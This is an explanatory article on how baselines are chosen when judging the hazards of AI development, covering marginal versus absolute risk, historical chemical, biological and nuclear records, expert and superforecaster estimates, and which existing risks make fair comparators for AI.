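# Choosing baseline risks against which to judge the hazards of AI development

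## What does it mean to judge AI's hazards against a baseline?

In risk assessment, a baseline is the situation or level of risk against which someone measures another risk. Almost every claim that the development of artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous, or safe enough, depends on a baseline, though the speaker often doesn't state it. A person who calls a new AI model dangerous may mean that the world would be safer with no AI at all, that the model is more dangerous than the ones already on sale, or that it poses a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

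The AI models in question are general-purpose. A single model writes text and software, answers questions in biology or chemistry, and can carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of practice by an association of leading AI developers, lists the extreme dangers its members plan for: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, AI help with attacks on computer systems, and models that act by themselves in ways that conflict with human intentions. Catastrophes of these kinds are rare or have never happened, so nobody can estimate their probability from a record of past accidents.

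### Hazard and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their AI systems are safe, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. A virus in a laboratory freezer is a hazard. The risk depends on the locks, who holds the keys, and how many people an outbreak would kill. An AI model that can explain how to grow the virus is also a hazard, and its risk depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to do harm and what they could learn without the model.

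Many tests of AI models only identify hazards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers usually base their limits on what a model can do, treating capability as a stand-in for risk. They argue that this captures the possibility of harm but often neglects the context, including the attackers a society faces.

A probability also has to be stated for a particular period. A yearly chance of 0.40%, if it stayed constant, would come to about 3.9% over ten years. If one author gives a yearly figure and another gives a figure for a decade, the difference between them partly reflects the length of the periods.

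### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total, with nothing subtracted. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a given AI model and the risk at the baseline. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, a proposal for assessing AI systems that replace existing processes, write it as a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the new system − risk at the baseline

A positive result means the new system adds risk, and a negative result means it reduces risk. Chen and colleagues treat risk as several separate quantities, including safety, security, fairness and cost, so a system can be better than the baseline on one and worse on another. One number is enough when the risk being compared is the chance of a single catastrophe.

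A model's marginal risk can be calculated only after someone picks a baseline, so two experts can both use the term correctly and arrive at different numbers for the same model. Definitions differ in how much of that choice they leave open. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as a difference from a baseline, without specifying which one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the risk a model adds beyond that "already posed by existing models or other technologies", which makes older AI models part of the baseline.

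Engineers in older industries also distinguish inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains after them. Both are absolute risks. A model can have a large residual risk but almost no marginal risk if the baseline risk is about as large.

### Three uses of a baseline

People choose baselines for different purposes, and a baseline that suits one purpose can mislead when someone borrows it for another.

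A counterfactual baseline describes what would happen without the AI system being assessed. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents an influential early framework of this kind for models that anyone can download and run. If a language model gives accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but Wikipedia carries the same information, the model duplicates an existing risk. Under the framework, analysts therefore establish the existing risk and defences before they look for anything a model adds. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against the framework and found six incomplete. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and with companies' closed models.

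A counterfactual baseline can also be a world that nobody will observe, such as one in which a developer kept its model on its own servers instead of publishing it. The baseline is then an estimate with its own errors. Several disputes about AI depend on such estimates: whether existing AI models belong in the baseline, how much a model helps an attacker who already has the internet, whether slower progress would be safer, and which other dangers would continue while the world waited.

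A baseline can serve as a yardstick that gives a sense of how large an unfamiliar risk is. In *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, part of a manual for chemical plant managers, Covello, Sandman and Slovic (1988) observed that most people know how long three feet is but have no such feel for a lifetime risk of 0.047. Comparing that number with a known risk, called the comparator, helps. The comparator needs no causal connection with the risk under study. The risk of nuclear war can show how large an AI risk is even if AI does not affect the chance of nuclear war. For this use, it matters how large the existing CBRN threats are and which of them resemble AI closely enough to make a fair comparison.

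A tolerance is a level of risk that people already accept, or that regulators allow, in some other activity. Aviation and nuclear power have numerical limits of this kind. People who argue that AI developers should meet the standards of those industries are using a tolerance, and their argument depends on whether AI is similar enough to aviation or nuclear power.

A baseline for comparing risks is easily mistaken for a level of risk that people should accept. *Common Misconceptions About Risk Communication* (US National Research Council, 1989) criticizes a common form of this mistake, the argument that because the public tolerates driving, which kills about 240 people per million each year, it ought to accept a chemical that kills 10 per million. House fires kill roughly a tenth as many people as driving does, yet no sensible homeowner ignores a faulty stove for that reason. Besides the size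 of a risk, people weigh what they get in return, whether they chose the exposure, and whether a cheap precaution exists.

People can judge the same risk differently when they see it compared with others. In *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*, Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990) asked 117 people to act as jurors in an imaginary trial of a company whose asbestos was in a school. All of them learned that three years at the school raised a pupil's lifetime risk of death by 0.23 per million. In the group given only that figure, 54% found the company guilty of exposing people to unreasonable risk. A second group was also given a table that listed eating peanut butter daily at 11 deaths per million and smoking at 88,000, along with a defence expert's testimony that the comparison was reassuring. In that group, 30% found the company guilty. The share was 52% in a third group, which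 also read a rebuttal saying that people's acceptance of one risk does not make a smaller one acceptable. The groups were small, the trial was artificial, and the table was presented with the expert's opinion, so the table may not explain all of the drop in guilty verdicts.

The 1988 manual ranked comparisons by how well an audience would receive them, with the same risk at two different times near the top and unrelated risks at the bottom. In a later test by other researchers, people rated one comparison of unrelated risks fairly well. Slovic and colleagues thought this might be because the message was presented only as a way to put the risk in perspective. The same reasoning seems right for AI. Comparing its risk with that of nuclear war is harmless as a statement about size, but becomes a problem when someone treats the comparison as permission to take the risk.

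### The main baselines in use

Williams and colleagues identify four baselines that AI developers and testers use. People arguing about AI policy use two more, an existing threat and an industry's accepted risk.

- Human performance: testers set people and the model the same task and compare the results. This shows whether a model can replace an expert, though it leaves open whether a criminal could have hired one.
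- The state of the world at a past date, for instance with the AI models available in 2023. A baseline frozen like this is a fixed baseline.
- The developer's own previous model, which isolates what the latest version adds.
- A competitor's model. This is a moving baseline, because it rises as rivals release stronger models, and some companies' rules let them relax their safeguards in response.
- An existing threat, such as nuclear war or a natural pandemic, usually as a yardstick.
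- The risk that another industry may impose on the public, as a tolerance.

The same baseline can be both the counterfactual and the limit. European transport regulation, for example, has a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. AI has no such settled convention. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed developers' published safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

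### An invented example

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose the yearly chance of a particular catastrophe is 0.20% in a world without AI, 0.35% with the AI models that already exist, and 0.40% once a developer releases a new model. Suppose also that the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1%.

| Baseline or comparator | Arithmetic | Risk in the new model's world |
|---|---|---|
| A world without AI | 0.40 ÷ 0.20 | Double, or 0.20 percentage points more |
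| A world with existing models | 0.40 ÷ 0.35 | 14% more, or 0.05 percentage points more |
| Nuclear war | 0.40 ÷ 1.00 | Two-fifths as likely |

A critic of AI could quote the doubling and the developer could quote the 14% increase, and both would be right. In 10,000 such years, the catastrophe would happen on average in 20 without AI, in 35 with the existing models and in 40 with the new one, while nuclear war would break out in 100. Every row of the table divides the same 40 by a different number, so the rows don't contradict each other.

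Each figure applies to a different decision. If the developer holds its model back, the yearly chance stays at 0.35% rather than returning to 0.20%, so this decision can change the chance by only 0.05 points. A government weighing AI policy as a whole has reason to look at the full 0.20 points, though three-quarters of that increase comes from models already released, and the government may not be able to reverse it.

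The comparison with nuclear war covers only probability. If a nuclear war would kill ten times as many people as the catastrophe, the catastrophe carries one twenty-fifth of the nuclear risk in expected deaths, not two-fifths. The rows also don't show whether the risk is acceptable. If a regulator capped the yearly chance of such a catastrophe at 0.01%, the risk without AI would already be twenty times the cap, and the new model alone would add five times the cap. The regulator would have to specify whether the cap applies to the total risk or only to what the model adds.

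A doubling of risk can be trivial or grave, so percentage increases need particular care. *Words or numbers?*, a review of research on how to describe side effects, describes how British media reports and letters to doctors warned in 1995 that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. The absolute increase was only 0.014 percentage points, but many women stopped taking the pill, and many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed. The doubling in the invented example adds 0.20 percentage points, about fourteen times as much. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, that is 2,000 more expected deaths a year.

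### Why marginal risk is usually easier to estimate

To estimate the absolute risk of an AI catastrophe, an analyst has to put a probability on every path to it, including paths nobody has thought of. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues (2024) regard the difficulty of estimating rare, severe events and unknown dangers as the main argument against setting numerical limits on AI risk at present. Nuclear engineers can start from how often components have failed in the past, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, numerical estimates for AI often come from consulting experts.

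Estimating a difference in risk requires less knowledge than estimating its absolute level. Suppose the analysts in the invented example have overlooked a danger that adds 0.30 percentage points in every world. The true figures are then 0.50%, 0.65% and 0.70%. All three original estimates were far too low, yet the new model still adds 0.05 points, because the shared error drops out of the subtraction. The relative increases do change. The new model now raises the risk by about 8% instead of 14%, and its world is 40% riskier than the one without AI, instead of twice as risky. The difference in points is therefore robust to a shared error, but a percentage increase still depends on the absolute level. Even the difference in points will be wrong if the overlooked danger interacts with AI. For example, a poorly guarded stock of a virus matters more once a model can explain how to use it.

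Researchers can also measure differences by experiment, giving one group of people an AI model and another only the internet, then setting both the same task. The gap between their results is the uplift, the increase in what a person can achieve with the model compared with other tools. Marginal risk also depends on the number of attempts, which researchers cannot learn from the experiment. If a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%, ten attempts a year yield an average of 0.1 extra successes, while a thousand yield ten. Bengio and colleagues therefore call marginal risk complex and context-dependent to estimate, even though it is the easier of the two quantities to estimate.

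Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to everyday systems, where the correct answer may be unknowable, years away, too expensive to establish, or something an organisation declines to record. In their example, two people in an office score each application, and a third steps in when the scores differ too widely. The office wants to replace one scorer with an AI model. Nobody knows which past decisions were right, so the office can't calculate the error rate of either arrangement, but it can run both on the same applications and compare how consistent they are. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because a scorer can make the same mistake every time.

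The human arrangement serves as the baseline because the office already tolerates it, and Chen and colleagues concede that organisations rarely measure the risk of such systems. Organisations accept these systems because they have caused no major failure or because nothing better was available. If the old system's risk was never measured, a marginal risk of zero means only that the new system is equally dangerous, without showing how dangerous either one is.

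## How large are the chemical, biological and nuclear risks that AI is compared with?

Some figures about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons come from counting attacks, accidents and deaths. But AI is usually compared with the risk of a war or epidemic that kills many millions of people, and the percentages quoted for events on that scale are mostly forecasts.

### The historical record

The United States is the only country that has used nuclear weapons in war. Its bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of that year. The bombs came from the Manhattan Project, a state programme that cost about $2 billion at the time and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

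Nuclear-armed states have since had several near misses that might have led to war. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false. In 1995 Russian commanders briefly treated a Norwegian research rocket as a possible attack.

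Near misses are hard to convert into a rate of nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* describes how some participants in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) listed near misses and gave each one a probability of ending in nuclear conflict. They had to decide which incidents counted, and some incidents may still be secret. Ten near misses in 80 years would imply a rate of about 0.13% a year if each had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear war, and about 1.3% a year if each had a 10% chance.

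The record of biological weapons consists mostly of accidents and failures. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, part of a large state weapons programme, and killed at least 66 people. For years Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult, had thousands of members, trained scientists and a lot of money. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive yet uncovered outside a state, but the programme killed nobody. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, the cult released botulinum toxin at several sites in 1990, but the toxin was harmless and the attacks went unnoticed. In 1993 it released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died, and residents complained of a smell, but no people were hurt.

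The cult killed eight people with sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. A fourteenth victim died in 2020. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a study of the cult's chemical and biological programmes, suggested that chemical weapons were the more accessible option for terrorists. At the report's launch, Danzig said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

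In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had a state laboratory's training and equipment. Bleek counts the letters and Aum's programme as the only two known non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or aerosolised biological weapons. Two efforts and five deaths are far too little data to estimate the rate of attacks that kill thousands.

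### What a nearly empty record can establish

An event that has never happened can still be fairly likely. If its yearly probability is p, the chance of getting through n years without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So n years without the event are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any yearly rate from zero up to about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

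No state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since Nagasaki. If the yearly chance of nuclear use is constant, the statistical "rule of three" gives it a 95% upper limit of about 3/81, or 3.7%. At that rate, the chance of nuclear use by the end of 2045 would be about even. The record is also consistent with a rate of 0.01% a year, which would make nuclear use unlikely for many centuries.

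The same limit applies to very large biological attacks. Williams notes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that there is no suspected case of a bioweapon killing more than 100,000 people. The absence of such an attack since 1945 is also consistent with an annual probability as high as 3.7%.

The approximation is inaccurate for very short records, which need the exact formula. ChatGPT brought general-purpose AI to a mass public in November 2022. Four years without an AI catastrophe are compatible with a yearly probability as high as 53%, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence that the risk is low.

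The rule assumes that every year carries the same risk, but the risk was plainly higher in 1962 than in a quiet year in the 1990s, so the limit applies at best to an average. It also depends on where the record starts. A count that begins just after Nagasaki leaves out the only war in which nuclear weapons were used. Participants in the tournament disagreed about how to treat the 1945 bombings. The most common base rate they gave for nuclear catastrophe was zero, because the bombings killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years, or 1.3% to 2.6% a year, and some set the Second World War aside as an exception. One team noted that such choices could change the answer tenfold or more.

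### The natural extinction rate

A much longer record gives a much tighter limit. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied similar reasoning to the survival of humanity. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They set t to 200,000 years, roughly the age of anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia, and asked how high μ could be before survival for that long became implausible.

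At a yearly extinction rate of 1 in 87,000, a 200,000-year survival record is ten times less likely than it would be with almost no risk. At 1 in 14,000 it is a million times less likely, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider higher rates almost ruled out. The rule of three gives a limit between these, 1 in 67,000. If the record begins with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the 1 in 87,000 limit falls to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, these limits correspond to a risk of between about 0.01% and 0.7%.

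A long record of survival might reflect luck rather than a low extinction rate, because only a species that has survived can examine its record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this by supposing that a species must pass a further step, such as developing language or science, before it can study its own past. If that step can happen early by chance, then under a high extinction rate the few species that reached it would mostly have done so quickly and would have short histories. A long history is therefore still evidence of a low rate. In their simplest model, correcting for this survival bias changes the limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two.

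The argument fails if the step always takes nearly 200,000 years. They find that implausible, partly because people in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour was widespread in Europe. The limits also fit the fossil record of other mammals, whose extinction could not bias human observers in the same way.

The limits cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, which excludes nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI. For nuclear war, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use John F. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war in 1962 were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the lower of those odds would imply a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction that year, more than four times their loosest limit on natural extinction risk.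 Kennedy was judging a single exceptional year, and the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption. Still, modest assumptions are enough to put a human-made risk above the natural one.

### Estimates for the century

Toby Ord, a philosopher and one of the paper's three authors, gave widely cited estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The term means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. He put the total risk at 1 in 6, with AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 and natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. These are one informed person's judgements, and Ord warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low.

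To convert a century's probability P into a yearly one, the formula is:

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/100)

Ord's 1 in 6 becomes 0.18% a year. Dividing by 100 gives nearly the same figure, 0.17%, but this shortcut becomes less accurate as P grows. For a 50% chance over a century, it gives 0.5% a year instead of the correct 0.69%. The formula also spreads the risk evenly over the century, which Ord did not assume. His 1 in 10 for AI averages about 0.1% a year, but if most of the danger fell within two decades, the yearly risk would be several times higher in those decades and close to zero afterwards.

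The XPT gathered estimates from many more people and defined the events more precisely. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 80 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years (over 800 million people today) and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives each group's median forecast. The expert figures come from specialists in each risk, except in the last row, which combines specialists from all the fields. The table also includes Ord's figures, as listed in Hadshar's account of the tournament's AI forecasts.

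| Source of risk | Catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters | Catastrophe by 2100, experts | Extinction by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, experts | Existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
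| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% | 16.7% |

The columns describe three different events, so it would be a mistake to compare a figure for catastrophe with one for extinction. Even the ranking of AI and nuclear risk depends on the event. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

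Much of the dispute over whether nuclear war could cause human extinction concerns nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. Some participants thought even a war between India and Pakistan could bring a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Participants also pointed out that some people live in places nobody would target, such as remote Pacific islands. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that nuclear war is a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one, and that its likelihood and consequences are highly uncertain.

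The expert columns come from small groups. Thirteen nuclear experts gave the nuclear forecasts, and only seven biological experts answered the final survey on catastrophe and extinction from pathogens. The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to a passage quoted in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Effective altruism is a movement with a strong interest in extinction risks.

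### Biological forecasts at different death tolls

The tournament's biological questions used several thresholds, and the answers are not entirely consistent. Experts expected 3.4 bioweapon attacks with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, and superforecasters expected two. These are expected numbers of attacks, not probabilities. Both are above the historical rate. Participants usually counted Japan's use of bioweapons against China in the Second World War as a past state attack on that scale, and mostly counted none by non-state groups.

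For attacks killing more than 100,000 people, the experts' median forecast fell to zero, while the superforecasters' medians came to about 0.19 attacks. Yet the experts gave engineered pathogens a 3% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, nearly four times the superforecasters' figure. The later date explains part of the difference between the experts' two forecasts. The use of medians may also contribute, since the median can be zero even when a minority gives high forecasts. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular causes. The experts may also have been considering a cause that the questions omitted, such as an AI releasing a pathogen by itself. The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked a separate panel how AI might change biological risk.

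Natural epidemics have a longer record, but forecasters deliberately predicted a lower risk than it implies. Most teams put the historical rate of epidemics that killed more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.1% to 0.5% a year, most often 0.3% to 0.35%. The more common figures imply a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The median forecasts for a non-engineered pathogen were 3.6% among superforecasters and 8.1% among experts. Participants cited vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance as reasons to go below the historical rate, though they recognised that travel and ageing populations raise the risk. Using the historical rate as the baseline gives a risk about three times the experts' forecast and six times the superforecasters'.

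### The nuclear forecasts for 2045

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) report the largest survey of nuclear experts so far in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* Between March and May 2024, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. A comparison group of 401 members of the public gave 10%.

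Estimates varied widely around the medians. The middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters from 0.15% to 2.3%. Spread over about 21 years, the experts' median is 0.24% a year, and their middle half runs from about 0.05% to almost 1%. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study with skilled forecasters and nuclear specialists, treats the amount of disagreement as a rough gauge of uncertainty. By that gauge, the risk of nuclear catastrophe, when used as a baseline for AI, is uncertain by a factor of about twenty.

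The forecasts also depend on political events. The median respondent said that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance by 2030 and thought it would roughly double the risk. The median expert also thought that adopting all of six policies, including a crisis communications network, would halve the risk. A nuclear estimate used as a baseline therefore needs a date. Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), an abstract for an October 2025 seminar, repeats the 5% and 1% figures, but they describe opinion in the spring of 2024.

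"Nuclear risk" can refer to events of vastly different severity. Williams, Karger and colleagues converted estimates from several older surveys into yearly rates, and the same formula can be used to add their own survey and the tournament's extinction question to the comparison.

| Event | Who gave the forecast | Median forecast | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack | 79 security experts, 2005 | 20% in 10 years | 2.2% |
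| Nuclear weapons used in combat | 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | 29% in 50 years | 0.68% |
| More than 10 million deaths | 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | 5% by 2045 | 0.24% |
| More than 10% of humanity dead | 13 nuclear experts, 2022 | 8% by 2100 | 0.11% |
| Human extinction | 13 nuclear experts, 2022 | 0.55% by 2100 | 0.007% |

The top figure is about 300 times the bottom one. The surveys asked different people in different years, so the table can't show exactly how much of that gap comes from severity. But severity must account for a large part of it, because every extinction is also a catastrophe and most nuclear attacks would be neither. Comparing the chance of extinction from AI with the chance of any nuclear attack therefore makes AI look far safer than comparing it with the chance of nuclear extinction. Ord's estimate for nuclear war, about 0.001% a year, is lower than every figure in the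 table even though his definition is broader than extinction.

### How reliable are the forecasts?

Participants in the tournament had money at stake and four months to persuade one another, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. The long-range forecasts can't be checked yet, but some of the short-range ones can. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes were known by 2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these questions, and accuracy had no clear relationship with a person's view of long-term risk. Short-range accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer the superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction to the experts' 6%.

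The AI forecasts are the most out of date. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Both groups expected slower progress in AI than occurred, so the comparison between the AI and nuclear rows reflects beliefs about AI that many participants may no longer hold.

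Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In the tournament's parallel survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. In comments on the tournament's announcement, an employee of the institute guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less affected by the format, and a reader replied that nobody knew how much less.

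These weaknesses affect the individual estimates more than comparisons between risks. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risk, so part of the disagreement comes from a general tendency to estimate high or low. When the same person estimates two risks, some of that tendency cancels out in the ratio. The superforecasters' figures are better for comparing risks than the experts', because mostly the same superforecasters estimated every risk, whereas the experts' AI and nuclear figures come from different specialists.

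## Which existing risks are suitable comparators for AI?

The best-known comparison of AI with existing risks is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies.

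The signatories made a claim about priority. They did not say that AI is as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone, or that the two dangers work in the same way. The Center went further in its own headline, which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Pollsters have since used the signatories' sentence word for word. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Someone could agree because they think AI is extremely dangerous, or because they think even a small chance of extinction deserves attention, so the polls don't show how large people think the risk is.

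### Seven tests of a comparator

A comparator can fit AI in one respect and fail in another. Seven questions help to tell these respects apart.

- Causal path: does the harm come about in a similar way?
- Actors: do similar people or organisations cause it?
- Data: are there enough past events to estimate its size?
- Severity: does it cover a similar range, from local harm to extinction?
- Reversibility: can people stop or repair the harm once it starts?
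- Control points: is there a scarce material, machine or step at which a government can intervene?
- Independence: would the risk be the same size if AI did not exist?

Few comparators pass every test, but most don't need to, because the tests that matter depend on how the comparator is used. A yardstick needs good data, similar severity and independence from AI. For a counterfactual baseline, the causal path and the actors matter more, because the analyst imagines the same attack with and without AI. For someone who wants to model AI treaties on nuclear ones, the control points matter most.

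The table applies the tests to misuse, in which a person uses an AI model to do harm. Loss of control of an AI system needs separate treatment.

| Test | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Cyberattack | Natural catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal path | Similar: skill is a barrier | Similar: skill is a major barrier | Partly similar: material is the main barrier | Very similar: the weapon is software | Different |
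| Actors | States and groups | States, rarely groups | States | States, gangs, individuals | None |
| Data | Some attacks | Very few attacks | One war and some near misses | Many small attacks, no mass-death event | Long record |
| Severity | Mostly local | Local to global | City to global | Mostly economic so far | Local to extinction |
| Reversibility | A release ends by itself | An outbreak can keep spreading | Nobody can recall a missile | Owners can often restore systems | Little once it starts |
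| Control points | Precursor chemicals | Pathogen stocks, made-to-order DNA | Uranium and plutonium | Few | Few |
| Independence from AI | Partial | Weak | Disputed | Very weak | Strong for asteroids and volcanoes |

Chemical weapons are a fair comparator for AI-assisted terrorism but a poor one for a global catastrophe, because the harm they can do is too limited. The Frontier Model Forum cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Tokyo killed 14. States have killed thousands with chemical weapons, but gas disperses, whereas a contagious virus spreads from one victim to the next.

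Biological weapons are a better comparator for AI misuse than nuclear weapons. A biological attack requires skill, some of which a model can supply, and its results could range from a failed release to a pandemic. For nuclear weapons, material is a bigger obstacle than knowledge, so an attacker who learned every step of building a bomb from a model would still need to obtain uranium. The drawback of using biological weapons is that there have been very few attacks from which to estimate a baseline risk.

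Cyberattack is the risk with the most direct causal link to AI, because a model can write the attack itself, while someone with instructions for growing a virus still has to grow it. Data on small attacks are plentiful, but no cyberattack has killed people on the scale of a pandemic, so anyone using the record to estimate the risk of a catastrophe has to extrapolate far beyond it.

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, assessed AI alongside five other hazards for the US government: nuclear war, pandemics, sudden climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. In its newsletter on the findings, RAND reported that global catastrophic risk had risen overall and would probably rise further over the next decade, but that the risk from supervolcanoes and impacts should stay constant. A constant risk with a long geological record is a good baseline, but it cannot serve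 as a counterfactual for AI misuse, because people do not deliberately cause supervolcanic eruptions.

The tests of similarity and independence therefore conflict. AI can affect risks that work through knowledge and software, and these are also the risks that most resemble its misuse. A comparator chosen for its similarity to AI will usually not be independent of it.

### When AI changes the comparator

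In Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), an August article on an 18-month series of expert meetings, the author concludes that AI changes "the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist". The article contains no measurements, but the project's main report, Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), sets out how this could happen, using a standard formula from national security:

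risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers attackers, their intentions and their abilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let an attack succeed, and consequence is the harm that follows. AI could raise all three by making attackers more capable, adding complexity that hides faults, and leaving less time to respond. Risk is the product of the three factors, so if AI raised each by a quarter, the risk would almost double (1.25³ ≈ 1.95). AI could also lower a factor, for instance by helping defenders find software flaws before attackers do.

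Today's biological risk is a problematic baseline for judging AI because it already includes any risk that AI adds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack would be 0.20% without AI, and that AI adds 0.10 percentage points. AI's contribution is half the risk without AI, but only a third of today's total of 0.30%. If AI adds 0.80 points instead, its contribution is four times the risk without AI, but only 80% of the new total of 1.00%. The added risk is eight times larger, yet its share of the total has risen only from 33% to 80%, and that share can never exceed 100%, however dangerous AI makes biology.

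Double counting is a related mistake. A forecaster might include a pathogen designed with AI under both "AI" and "engineered pathogens". Adding the two risk estimates then overstates the total, and ranking one above the other means little unless the forecaster has said which category the overlap belongs to.

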